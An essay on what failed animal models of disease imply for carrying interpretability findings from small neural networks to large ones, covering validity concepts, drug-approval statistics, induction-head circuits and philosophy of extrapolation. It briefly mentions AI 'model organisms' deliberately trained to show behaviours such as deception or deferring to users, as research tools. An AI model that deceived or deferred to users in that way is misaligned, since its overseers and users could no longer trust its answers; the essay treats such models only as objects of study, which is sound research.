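# What failed animal models imply for carrying findings from small neural networks to large ones

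## Animal models, small networks and the terms used to compare them

An animal model of a disease is a laboratory animal that has the disease, or something close to it. Researchers use it to study what causes the disease and to test treatments before trying them on people. Many treatments that work in the animals fail in patients. Researchers who study artificial neural networks depend on a similar substitution. Frontier models, the most capable language models of their time, are too large for anyone to trace in full, so researchers often work out how a small network does something and expect a large one to do it the same way. In both fields, the source is the system researchers study (a mouse, a small network) and the target is the system they want to know about (a patient, a frontier model).

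### Animal models of disease

*Animal Models* (Maximino, Arndt and van der Staay, 2019), an encyclopedia entry about behavioural neuroscience, sorts animal models by how the animals come to have the condition being studied. Some animals develop it naturally, through old age or a spontaneous mutation. Breeders can exaggerate a trait by mating the highest or lowest scorers for many generations. Often the experimenter causes the condition directly, by deleting or inserting a gene, destroying a small region of the brain, inducing a stroke, giving a drug that disrupts memory, or keeping the animal under chronic stress. Healthy animals are also used, mainly to test whether a compound is toxic.

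Maximino and colleagues reserve the word "model" for what they call a simulation, an animal whose disorder probably has causes like those of the human disorder. They distinguish this from a screening test, which only has to identify drugs that will work, even if the biology behind it is quite unlike the patient's.

Laboratories also try to make their animals alike. The Wistar Institute in Philadelphia standardised its rats in 1906, and low variability made results easier to reproduce. But a highly standardised animal can be less representative of its varied targets, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Some laboratories now reintroduce variety, for instance by exposing very clean mice to microbes.

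### From animal study to approved drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, describes preclinical research in *Step 2* of its series for patients on drug development. At this stage, developers must find out whether a drug can cause serious harm before any person takes it. Safety studies typically give high doses to two animal species for 30 or 90 days, after which pathologists examine the organs. The developer includes the animal results in its application to begin human trials, and the FDA has 30 days to respond.

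Three phases of trials follow. The FDA's *Step 3* gives their typical sizes and pass rates. Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months to find out how much of the drug the body tolerates. Researchers use the animal data to help set the doses. About 70% of drugs go on to phase 2, which gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients for several months to two years. This is the first serious test of the prediction, drawn from the animal model, that the drug acts against the disease. About a third of drugs pass. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to show whether the treatment benefits them, and 25 to 30% of drugs pass. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 pass all three phases, though a drug can also drop out for reasons unrelated to the animal work.

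A company whose drug succeeds in human trials applies for approval. The FDA long expected two large controlled trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 the agency's leaders made one trial the default, and in June a revised draft of the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* explained how companies can rely on a single trial. European regulators object to a rigid default of this kind. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026) notes that results from animal models can count as confirmatory evidence. A mouse study can therefore support both a company's request to begin human trials and, years later, its application for approval.

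### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words. The network's parameters are the numbers that determine what it computes. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions. A toy model is a small network that researchers train on a simple, usually synthetic task so that they can analyse it fully. It may have a few thousand parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

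Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design whose parts Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. At each token's position the network keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which at first encodes only the token itself. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then

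h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Since every part only adds, the stream at the end is the original encoding plus the sum of everything that the layers wrote. This is a great convenience to anyone who wants to take the network apart, because it lets them ask how much each part contributed.

The attention module moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then copies information from those positions to the current one in proportion to the weights. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed at the current position matches a "key" computed at each of those positions. The MLP handles each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number, its activation, from the stream at that position. Barez and colleagues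 report that single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally. A feature may be represented by a pattern spread over many neurons.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers to turn it into an assistant. Many of the small networks used in research have only been pretrained, and toy models have had neither kind of training.

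### Circuits and induction heads

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their interactions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. A common test is to transplant activations. The researcher runs the network on "the capital of Italy is", stores the activations of one component, and inserts them into that component while the network processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about which country the prompt names. Researchers use many such tests to find a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

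The best-known example is the induction head, which is part of a circuit that predicts "B" after a text of the form "A B … A". If a text has mentioned Lake Tanganyika and later reaches the word "Lake" again, the circuit predicts "Tanganyika". *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the circuit's two heads, which sit in different layers.

1. The first is a previous-token head. At every position it puts its weight on the position just before and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "Tanganyika" now holds two pieces of information: the token is "Tanganyika", and the token before it was "Lake".
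2. The second is the induction head proper. At the second "Lake", its query matches any position marked as coming after "Lake". That is the position of "Tanganyika", so the head copies "Tanganyika" from there and raises its probability as the next token.

One layer is not enough for this mechanism, because the second head can find a match only after the first head has copied information about "Lake" to the position of "Tanganyika". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies the mechanism in about the simplest network that can implement it, which has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. The training data are synthetic pairs of items and labels, and the network has to give the label of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence.

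Researchers first found induction heads in a small network with two layers of attention and nothing else. Networks with one layer did not have them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) then argued that these heads play a major part in how large models learn in context, that is, how they pick up a pattern or a task from the prompt with no further training. Later work has complicated this account without overturning it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head in language models, which copies whole words or concepts rather than single tokens. Models use this second type to translate words, but they need the first type to repeat nonsense exactly.

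### Two meanings of "model organism"

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the mouse, whereas an animal model is an animal used to study a particular condition, such as a mouse with an induced stroke. The term "model organism" was rare before the 1990s and spread with the projects to sequence genomes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list that included the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish, a roundworm and baker's yeast. Being on the list brought status and money. Biologists return to these species because they are cheap to keep and quick to breed, and because so many others have studied them that an odd result can usually be compared with something in the literature.

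AI researchers use "model organism" mostly for a language model that they have deliberately trained to show some behaviour, such as deception, so that they can study it. In biological terms that is much closer to the mouse with the stroke than to the mouse as a species, and "planted-behaviour model" is a clearer name for it. (A network whose developers left out one stage of training has its own counterpart, the knockout mouse, which lacks a gene and so shows what the gene normally does.)

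AI researchers also use the term in its biological sense. Sharkey and colleagues ask which network should be the fruit fly of interpretability. They want one that is open, cheap, representative of many systems, trained on public data by a repeatable procedure, and available in several copies trained from different random starting values. Researchers have mostly settled for networks that meet only some of these conditions, such as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, or a small transformer that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock.

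### Kinds of validity

Biologists have a vocabulary for the ways in which a source can be good or bad, and most of it carries over to networks.

A finding is internally valid if it is true of the system in which researchers obtained it. If an experimenter gives a drug to the livelier mice, and knows which mice received it when scoring their behaviour, the apparent benefit may come from the choice of mice or from the scoring. Studies of networks can go wrong in similar ways. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept off a network's activations, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that it can succeed on activations that have no effect on the output, so the information it finds may be information the network never uses. They also list "interpretability illusions", explanations that looked convincing but later proved false of the network they were meant to explain.

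A finding that is true of the source has external validity if it also holds in the target. A drug may work in inbred mice that live in bare cages but fail in people, whose genes and surroundings vary far more. The induction circuit is real and well understood in two-layer networks, but its external validity depends on whether the same circuit does the copying in a frontier model.

The remaining kinds of validity concern how closely the source resembles the target. Face validity means that the source looks like the target condition. A faint sound just before a loud one normally dampens the startle response. This dampening is weaker in many people with schizophrenia, so researchers take a similar weakness in rodents as a sign that their model resembles the illness. Maximino and colleagues put little weight on such resemblances. Some patients lack the deficit, and it also occurs in other disorders.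 A toy network that completes "A B … A" with "B" has face validity as a model of a large network that repeats a name, because their outputs match.

Construct validity means that the source shares the target's causes. Chronic stress can bring on depression in people and something like it in animals, so a stressed rat has some construct validity as a model of depression. A rat whose olfactory bulbs have been removed has less. It learns poorly and overreacts, and antidepressants reverse these effects, but patients do not become depressed by losing their olfactory bulbs. The toy network has construct validity only if the large model copies with the same pair of heads. Feucht and colleagues found two routes by which a model can copy a word, so the output alone may not show which one the model used.

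A source has predictive validity if its response to a treatment predicts the target's response. An animal model of anxiety should respond to drugs that calm patients and to drugs that worsen their anxiety, while a drug that does not work in patients should not appear to work in the animal. Amphetamine does not reduce anxiety, but it can look like a calming drug in some animal tests because it changes how much the animal moves. For a network, the treatment might be to disable a component. Disabling the induction head in the two-layer toy model should stop the copying, because the model has no other way to do it. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token-copying heads in language models, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. One could have predicted the loss of exact copying from the toy model, but not the paraphrasing.

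Theorists generally rank construct validity above predictive validity, but in practice most researchers seem to care more about whether known drugs work in the animal. Maximino and colleagues warn that this can be circular. If a behaviour counts as anxiety because anti-anxiety drugs reduce it, its response to those drugs is not evidence that the animal is anxious.

### The inference from source to target

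Animal researchers and interpretability researchers both rely on three premises when they infer that a mechanism found in one system (the source) also operates in another (the target). The first is that the mechanism produces a certain behaviour or disease in the source. The second is that the target shows the same behaviour or disease. The third is that the two systems are alike in whatever respects led the source to have that mechanism and not another. Weak internal validity undermines the first premise. Construct validity concerns the third, which is usually the hardest to establish.

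Mice and people share ancestors, which lends the third premise some support. Networks have no ancestors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether they can serve as model organisms at all. The philosopher Hardalupas argues that no principle determines which creatures a network's results should extend to. On this view a network is less like the mouse than like the squid, whose giant nerve fibre made one particular problem easy to study. This objection applies to networks as stand-ins for animals and people. When the target is another network, a shared design, a shared training objective and often much shared training text take the place of common descent. How much two networks share varies a great deal. A two-head toy network trained on synthetic labels shares the attention operation with a frontier model and little else. Two networks from one model-size suite,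 a family that developers train in the same way on the same data, differ in hardly anything except size.

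## How often results in animals fail in humans

A translational failure is a result obtained in animals that does not hold when researchers test it in humans. The failure rate depends on what counts as the same result and which results are included in the total. In *Animal to human translation*, Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019) at first counted a translation as successful only if a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, reproduced the main result of the animal experiments, whether positive, negative or neutral. Few of the papers they collected gave enough detail to apply this rule, so they accepted any quantitative measure of agreement between animals and people. Across 121 references, the reported success rates ranged from 0 to 100%.

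Some of that spread comes from the choice of measure, and critics and defenders of animal models can quote different, accurate figures from the same data. In one data set that Leenaars and colleagues reworked, tests in rats and dogs predicted the human result correctly 74% of the time. The tests predicted 76% of the positive results in people. But only 68% of the positive results in animals recurred in people, compared with 79% of the negative ones.

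Half of this information is usually missing when the question is whether a drug works. Developers seldom test a drug in people if it did not work in animals, so nobody knows how many useful drugs animal tests have wrongly eliminated. It is also unclear which measure to use. In *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, Huang, Pawel and colleagues simulated nine ways of judging whether a human trial confirms the earlier animal studies. None was best under all conditions, so statistics alone cannot determine the choice.

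Many studies therefore record whether each treatment reaches a first human study, a randomised trial or approval, instead of comparing its results in animals and humans. This is much easier, but a treatment can stop along the way for reasons unrelated to the animal results.

### How far treatments get

The central figure in the current debate comes from *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* by Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024). They gathered 122 systematic reviews of how well treatments carry over from animals to people, covering 54 diseases and 367 interventions, mostly drugs but also surgery, diets and behavioural therapies. For each intervention, they looked up the first animal study, the first human study, the first randomised trial and any approval. The main figures cover only the 281 interventions whose first animal study was at least ten years old, because newer ones have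 not had time to advance far towards approval.

| Field | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Won approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory disease, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health disorders | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal disease | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

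Most of these groups are very small. The 20% approval rate for cancer, for example, is three treatments out of 15. Circulatory disease accounts for well over half of the sample but almost none of the approvals. Without it, the approval rate would be about one in ten, so the 5% depends heavily on which diseases the reviewers chose.

Other features of the sample bias the figure in the opposite direction. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that people write reviews of translation mainly in fields where something has already translated, which would make the 5% too high. For 49 treatments, nearly a third of those that reached a human study, the first animal experiment appeared after the first clinical one, so it did not predict the clinical result.

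### How 86% and 5% can both be true

Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in people. Many readers took this for the share of positive animal results that were also positive in people, which is not how it was calculated. Fierce Biotech's *Despite high concordance and initial translation, why do animal studies rarely lead to approvals?* reported that positive outcomes matched about 86% of the time. In *New study finds that "just 5% of animal-tested drugs" make it to market*, written for Understanding Animal Research, a British group that argues for animal experiments, Magee (2024) said that 86% of positive animal results became positive results in human trials.

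Ineichen and colleagues took the 62 treatments that had at least five published animal studies and had also gone into people. For each treatment they compared two proportions:

ratio = (share of clinical studies that were positive) ÷ (share of animal studies that were positive)

Across all the treatments, 79% of the 1,496 animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the 515 clinical studies. The ratio of the clinical rate to the animal rate, averaged over the treatments, was 0.86. The methods section describes this ratio as animal over clinical, but that must be reversed, since animal studies were positive more often and the value is below one.

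A ratio like this can be high even when animal results don't predict human ones. Suppose half of the animal studies of some drug are positive, and so are half of the clinical studies. The ratio is a perfect 1, yet someone who had read all the animal studies could predict the result of the next clinical trial no better than chance. The ratio for neurological diseases was 0.99, although Ineichen and colleagues name Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury as fields where promising animal results have led to little practical treatment.

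The 86% and the 5% also describe different treatments. The 62 had all been studied extensively and tested in people. Half of the 281 had never been tested in people, so that half are not, strictly speaking, translational failures.

Approval requires much more than a positive study. Ineichen and colleagues counted a study as positive if its own authors had concluded that the treatment helped, on any outcome, and they included small studies without a control group. In randomised trials, the positive share fell to 50%. To win approval, a drug also has to be acceptably safe and do enough good to matter to patients, and somebody has to pay for the large trials, which they usually won't do unless they expect a market. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the benefit, since a trial with a small benefit counts as positive just like an experiment with an enormous one. In one review in the collection,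 of a virus that attacks tumours, 80 to 100% of tumours regressed in animals, against 0 to 24% in people.

Ineichen and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. Regulators and large trials may set standards so strict that good treatments fail to meet them, or animal studies and early human studies may share design flaws, such as missing randomisation, that lead both to the same wrong conclusion. They favour the second explanation. Melatonin and stem cells for stroke count as successes in animals and in early trials, but neither has become standard care.

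Magee cites a second 86%, from a 2017 analysis by a consortium of drug companies, as the rate at which animals predict safety in people. It measures something different from the first. Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, explain that across 182 drugs, people showed no toxicity 86% of the time when the animals had shown none, but showed toxicity only 43% of the time when the animals had. The animal tests detected 48% of the toxicity that later appeared in people. These numbers imply that only about a fifth of cases involved toxicity in people, so predicting "safe" every time, without any animal tests, would have been right about 80% of the time. The comparison may understate the value of animal tests, because it leaves out the most poisonous compounds, which were never given to people.

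### Drugs for acute injury

In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of experimental treatments for acute injuries such as burns, lung damage and spinal cord injury. More than 90% of the studies used rats or mice. The treatments have had at least 15 years to reach patients. For 251 of the studies (20%), the reviewers found evidence that the treatment had gone on to human trials for the same or a related use.

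Those 251 studies yielded 100 different treatments with enough clinical data to classify. Seventeen were devices or physical methods such as cooling the patient, which left 83 drugs. Three of the 83 won approval as the first of their class for the use tested in animals: palifermin, human growth hormone and a bone-growth protein called rhBMP-2. That is 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 10.1%.

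Entwistle and colleagues call 3.6% the true regulatory success rate for novel preclinical therapies, but it covers only the 83 drugs that had already moved from rodents into trials. The rate for all the drugs tested in the rodents must be lower. It cannot be calculated from the 1,257 studies, because many of them tested the same drug; erythropoietin alone accounts for 17.

Only 15 of the other 80 drugs, or 18% of the full set, definitively failed in clinical trials. Four won approval for the tested use with some qualification, for instance because an earlier drug of the same class had opened the way. Five are approved only in certain countries. Twenty-nine are approved for some other condition, and many drugs of that kind were on the market before anyone tested them in injured rats. Another 27 have no approval, among them supplements such as curcumin that have no regulatory route. The success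 rate ranges from 3.6% to 49%, depending on which of these groups are counted as successes.

Progesterone for traumatic brain injury, one of the 15, is a very clear example of a treatment that worked in animals but failed in humans. Entwistle and colleagues found 12 rodent studies of it, and other work had reported strong effects across dozens of studies. Two large trials with a total of 2,077 patients then found no benefit over placebo.

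Of the seven drugs approved for the tested use, with or without qualification, six later had what Entwistle and colleagues class as a major safety problem. In one trial of growth hormone in critically ill adults, 44% of the treated patients died, against 18% of the others. Entwistle and colleagues added this safety analysis after writing their protocol and call it exploratory. They work at the Pebble Institute and at a biotechnology company, Pebble Biotechnology Laboratories, and they argue that anyone who proposes further rodent studies of acute injury must now justify them.

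### The dispute over the 5% figure

By June 2026, 86 works had cited Ineichen and colleagues. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, sorted them by their stance on animal experiments: 10 defended them, 12 criticised them, 22 promoted methods without animals and 39 took no side. The other three were Sueur's own. Sueur did the sorting alone and opposes animal experiments on both ethical and scientific grounds. By Sueur's account, even the ten defences supported animal experiments only in particular fields, such as critical illness, where several organs fail at once and cells in a dish cannot reproduce this.

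The defenders' best case starts from the purpose of animal tests, which is to help show how a drug acts and whether it is safe enough to try in a person. Magee compares them to a car's annual inspection, which does not measure the top speed. The tests also come midway through a process in which most of the work involves no live animal. A drug that fails in patients has passed the chemistry and cell tests too, so the whole process failed, not just the animal tests.

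Groenen took the argument further in a 2026 letter, whose main points Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) set out and respond to in *Six decades of evidence*. Groenen argues that drugs often fail in patients because people chose the wrong target in the body, the wrong patients or the wrong dose. After the drug company AstraZeneca overhauled how it made such decisions, its success rate rose from 4% to 19%, though it also changed its laboratory methods. Groenen also points out that every such count leaves out the drugs stopped by animal tests, so the tests get no credit for stopping them.

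Sueur, who makes the critics' best case, accepts that money, manufacturing and poor trial design sink many drugs and that none of this counts against the animals. But when a drug turns out to be useless or harmful in people, results in some animal had pointed the other way. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 data sets on why drugs had failed in clinical trials between 1963 and 2016. Biological reasons, mainly too little effect or too much toxicity, accounted for 77% of failures on average, and commercial and other reasons for the rest. Several members of the team belong to organisations that campaign against animal experiments or develop alternatives to them. Sueur adds that results in animals have repeatedly failed to carry over to people in diseases as different as brain injury and stomach cancer.

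More rigorous animal studies tend to report smaller effects. Sueur also concludes from this that rigour cannot fix the animal model, but this argument is weaker, because effects in humans are usually smaller too. A rigorous study that finds a modest benefit in mice may predict the human result better than a careless study that finds a very large one.

In their reply to Groenen, Filipova and colleagues concede that they never measured how well animals predict anything, and that the 77% counts the reasons companies gave. But they argue that Groenen's sources do not show that bad decisions are the main cause, and that nobody knows whether the drugs stopped by animal tests would have worked in people.

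The two sides disagree about how to interpret "lack of efficacy", an entry the usual tallies use for two kinds of failure. If a drug hit its target in patients but the disease continued, the animal's disease was probably not the patients' disease, and the model lacked construct validity. If doctors gave the drug too late or at too low a dose, the animal results may still have been correct.

### The approval rate of all drugs in trials

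A 5% success rate is not far below the rate for drugs in general. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the chance that a new drug entering phase 1 will reach the market at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, close to what the FDA's typical pass rates imply. Chancellor (2024) traces the more familiar benchmark, 10.4%, to a 2014 article. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, object that such benchmarks come from short periods and biased methods, so the fall from 10.4% to 6.7% may be partly an artefact. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, reports that success rates held steady in 2025.

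A fair comparison counts only treatments that had reached human studies. In the sample of Ineichen and colleagues, 50% of treatments reached a human study and 5% were approved, so one in ten of those tested in people won approval. The acute-injury drugs did worse, at 3.6%, but the confidence interval includes one of the rates for drugs in general, 6.7%, and just excludes the other, 10.4%. On these numbers, neither group clearly failed more often in human trials than drugs in general.

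This does not rule out animal models as a cause of failure, because ordinary drugs are also tested in animals, so the benchmark already includes any errors from those tests. To measure how much the tests contribute, one would need a comparable set of treatments that reached people without them. Ineichen and colleagues suggest looking at medical devices, which are largely developed without animal testing, and suspect that their success rate might be just as modest.

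Filipova and colleagues put the failure rate for drugs entering trials in the 2000s and 2010s at about 91%. If 77% of those failures were biological, then of every 100 drugs that enter trials, about 9 win approval, 21 fail for commercial or other reasons, and 70 fail for biological ones. Misleading animal results could therefore explain at most about 70 of the failures, and those 70 include drugs that failed because they were given at the wrong dose or to the wrong patients.

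Better models might prevent fewer failures than that. Between 1991 and 2000, the share of failures caused by the way the body absorbs and breaks down a drug fell from about 40% to under 10%. The overall failure rate did not fall, possibly because drugs that would once have failed for that reason later failed for another.

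## The argument from failed animal models to caution about small networks

The record of drugs that worked in animals and failed in patients suggests an argument for caution about small networks:

1. Findings in animals often fail in humans, even though the species share most of the mechanisms involved.
2. These failures have causes that researchers can identify.
3. Some of the same causes are present when researchers carry a finding from a small network over to a large one.
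4. Researchers should therefore test such a finding in the large network before they rely on it.

This modest conclusion leaves open how many findings from small networks would pass the test. One could reach it without considering mice, since any inference from one system to another can go wrong. The animal record adds a list of ways in which reasonable inferences did go wrong. The strength of the argument depends on how closely that list matches what happens in networks.

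### Shared mechanisms and known causes

Premise 1 is safe if "often" is not read too strongly, since half of the treatments behind the 5% approval rate never reached a human study. The argument needs only cases where an inference from one species to another failed even though the two were closely similar, not a failure rate. Green gives a striking case in *Animal Models of Human Disease*. Chimpanzees and humans share about 99% of their protein-coding sequences, yet AIDS researchers in the 1980s and 1990s found that chimpanzees infected with HIV did not develop the symptoms that patients had.

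LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, explain why such cases should be expected. Evolution can preserve a function while changing how the body carries it out. Cats, pigs, rats and people can all dispose of phenol, a toxic compound, by attaching a molecule that makes it dissolve in water. People attach sulphate to about 80% of the phenol and glucuronic acid to 12%. For rats, the figures are 45% and 40%. Pigs use glucuronic acid for 95% of it, so a researcher who studied only pigs would have wrongly concluded that people rely mainly on glucuronic acid. LaFollette and Shanks call inferring a shared mechanism from a shared function the "modeler's functional fallacy". A researcher could make the same mistake by inferring that two networks share a mechanism because their outputs match.

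They also warn against inferring a shared mechanism from shared ancestry. Their phenol example supports this less well than they thought. They took pigs to be closer relatives of humans than rats are, but genome comparisons have since placed rodents closer, so the closer relative was the better model. Their cancer figures support the warning better. Rats and mice are close relatives, but when chemicals were tested for whether they cause cancer, the results in the two species matched for only 70% of them, and agreement fell to 51% for cancer at a particular site.

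Premise 2 holds for many individual failures, but it is harder to defend for the record as a whole because researchers disagree about the main cause. Green describes one camp that blames poorly designed experiments and wants better animal studies, and another that wants to move to methods without animals. If careless experiments explain most of the failures, interpretability researchers should mainly do more careful work on small networks, and the step up in size may be a minor worry. If differences between species explain most of them, more careful work on small networks won't help. Until this is settled, premise 2 lists possible causes with little indication of which matter most.

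### Models that suggest and models that test

Some of the quarrel over animal models comes from judging two different uses by one standard. LaFollette and Shanks separate them.

A hypothetical analogical model only has to suggest ideas that are worth testing. Élie Metchnikoff arrived at a theory of human immunity, in which certain cells eat invaders, after he watched mobile cells digesting material inside transparent starfish larvae. The larval and human cells work by quite different mechanisms, but this didn't matter because the larvae only suggested the idea, and others could test it on human cells. There should still be some reason to expect that a model will help other scientists. An animal whose body performs the same function as ours probably will, but a scientist who has a good idea about phenol while listening to Beethoven might be the only one the music helps.

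Causal analogue models are used for a harder task, testing causal claims about people. The reasoning is that the source and the target share properties a to e, and the source also has property f, so the target probably has f too. LaFollette and Shanks set three conditions for this inference.

1. The shared properties must be causal ones.
2. They must be causally connected with f in the source, as its causes or its effects.
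3. There must be no causally relevant differences between source and target.

They conclude that animals are good models for suggesting hypotheses but probably poor ones for testing them, because the third condition usually fails. In their view, even famous successes such as insulin and the work on polio came from using animals to suggest hypotheses.

Taken literally, the third condition would rule out almost every inference, including those from one group of patients to another. LaFollette and Shanks allow for degrees, so larger differences mean less confidence. They also consider the reply that a partial match is enough. Suppose source and target share mechanisms a, b and c but differ in the rest. An inference based on those three works only if they operate independently of whatever differs. Nobody can assume this independence in a transformer. An induction head in a large model reads from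 a residual stream that every earlier layer has added to, and most of those layers have no counterpart in a two-layer network.

Green reports the philosopher Marcel Weber's more hopeful view that biological mechanisms form a hierarchy, and that the lower levels tend to be alike across species even where the higher capacities differ. If neural networks are similar, a finding about how one attention head moves information between positions should carry over from small networks to large ones more reliably than a finding about how a model plans an answer.

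Another defence of animal models appeals to their track record rather than to mechanisms. Every known human carcinogen, about thirty by one count, also causes cancer in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks reply that in one set of tests, 19 of 20 chemicals that are probably harmless to people also caused cancer in rats. A test that is nearly always positive will catch every carcinogen even if it can't distinguish carcinogens from harmless chemicals. They add that a good record with one family of chemicals does not extend to other families. Both replies apply to a list of circuits that researchers have found in both small and large networks. The list means little without the circuits that failed to carry over, and researchers did not choose its tasks at random. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study,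 and they report that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

This distinction makes the argument's conclusion more precise. A small network needs checking when researchers use it as a causal test, but not when they use it as a source of hypotheses. The two-layer network gave researchers a good hypothesis about how language models copy text. Anyone who uses it to predict what disabling an attention head will do in a frontier model is using it as a causal test.

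The argument from animals to networks is itself an extrapolation. The history of drug development can suggest where to look for problems in interpretability, but it can't establish that those problems exist.

### The extrapolator's circle

A toxicologist who wants to show that a rat and a person are alike in every way that matters for some disease needs detailed knowledge of the disease in people. But, as LaFollette and Shanks point out, a toxicologist with that knowledge would already know most of what they hoped to learn from the rat. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in a book that Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

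One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott notes that an awkward consequence is that the less people know about the two systems, the fewer reasons for doubt they will have, so extrapolation looks most justified where they know least.

Steel's own way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the source. Then they compare source and target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter, preferably late stages through which every effect has to pass. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, lays this out as a chain, with C as the exposure and Y as the disease:

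C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose the species are likely to differ only at Z and E, and that C can affect Y only through E. Then it is enough to check E, because if a change in C still changes E in the target, any differences earlier in the chain were not large enough to block the effect.

Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds. It causes liver cancer in rats but did not appear to in mice, so toxicologists had to decide which animal was more like people. The early steps of its metabolism are similar in all three species, and if anything faster in mice. In the next phase, mice detoxify the product extremely well, but rats and people do not. The poison binds to DNA in rat livers and leaves a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells grown in a dish. They concluded that the rat was the better model, without dosing anybody or tracing the full process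 in a human body. Trott reasonably cautions that they were comparing human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, so part of any difference in the size of the effect might come from the dish.

Khosrowi accepts that the method can work but thinks the aflatoxin case was a favourable one. People had already eaten contaminated food, and some had developed liver cancer. Many also carried hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, so researchers needed to know how much of the cancer was due to aflatoxin. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns an intervention that nobody has yet tried in the target. For example, researchers may want to know whether free bed nets that reduced malaria in one region will also reduce it in another, where people may use them for fishing. Records from the second region can't show how people there would use nets they have not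 yet received. Researchers can hand out nets and see, but then they no longer need the first region's results. Khosrowi suggests checking parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net.

Most of these obstacles disappear when researchers have access to a network's internals, because they can observe and interfere with any stage of a suspected mechanism in the large model itself. The requirement that every effect pass through one stage is still a problem. Language models can copy by more than one route, so finding the token-copying circuit in a large model does not show that all copying depends on it. But researchers can test whether it does by disabling the circuit and seeing what copying remains, a kind of experiment that toxicologists can rarely do on people.

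The circle applies in full to models that do not exist yet, because a developer who wants to know how next year's model will work has no target to examine at any stage. This is an extreme form of predictive extrapolation, and it is common in AI safety, where much of the concern is about systems more capable than the current ones.

### How networks differ from animals

Premise 3 requires only that the two fields share some cause of failure, and there are several candidates. Experiments on networks can be weak, and researchers can report only their successes. Planting a behaviour in a model may damage it in other ways, much as inducing a disease can in an animal. The post *your model organisms might be fried* reports that one model trained to defer to users formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before the training. One of the developers replied that they had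 trained it in a format without reasoning, which probably explains the drop. Researchers can identify such a cause, but anyone who missed it could mistake the damage for a side effect of deference.

If a weak experiment produces a false finding about a small network, the finding is false before anyone carries it over to a large one, so weak experiments do not show that size itself is a problem. Testing in the large network would expose the false finding anyway. The differences between networks and animals could weaken or strengthen the causes of failure that concern the step from source to target, which are misleading similarity and size.

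Small networks have several advantages over animals as models. Sharkey and colleagues write that the access and control researchers have over artificial minds is "simply not possible in biological systems". Researchers can read every parameter and activation. They can copy a network exactly, change one component in the copy and give both the same input, which is like having a control animal identical to the treated one in every other respect. They can also train new networks at intermediate sizes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) covers nine training runs at each of four sizes in the Pythia suite, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott ran the analysis on a laptop. Biologists also have animals of intermediate size, but each species has its own evolutionary history, so any difference between a mouse and a dog may come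 from that history rather than from size.

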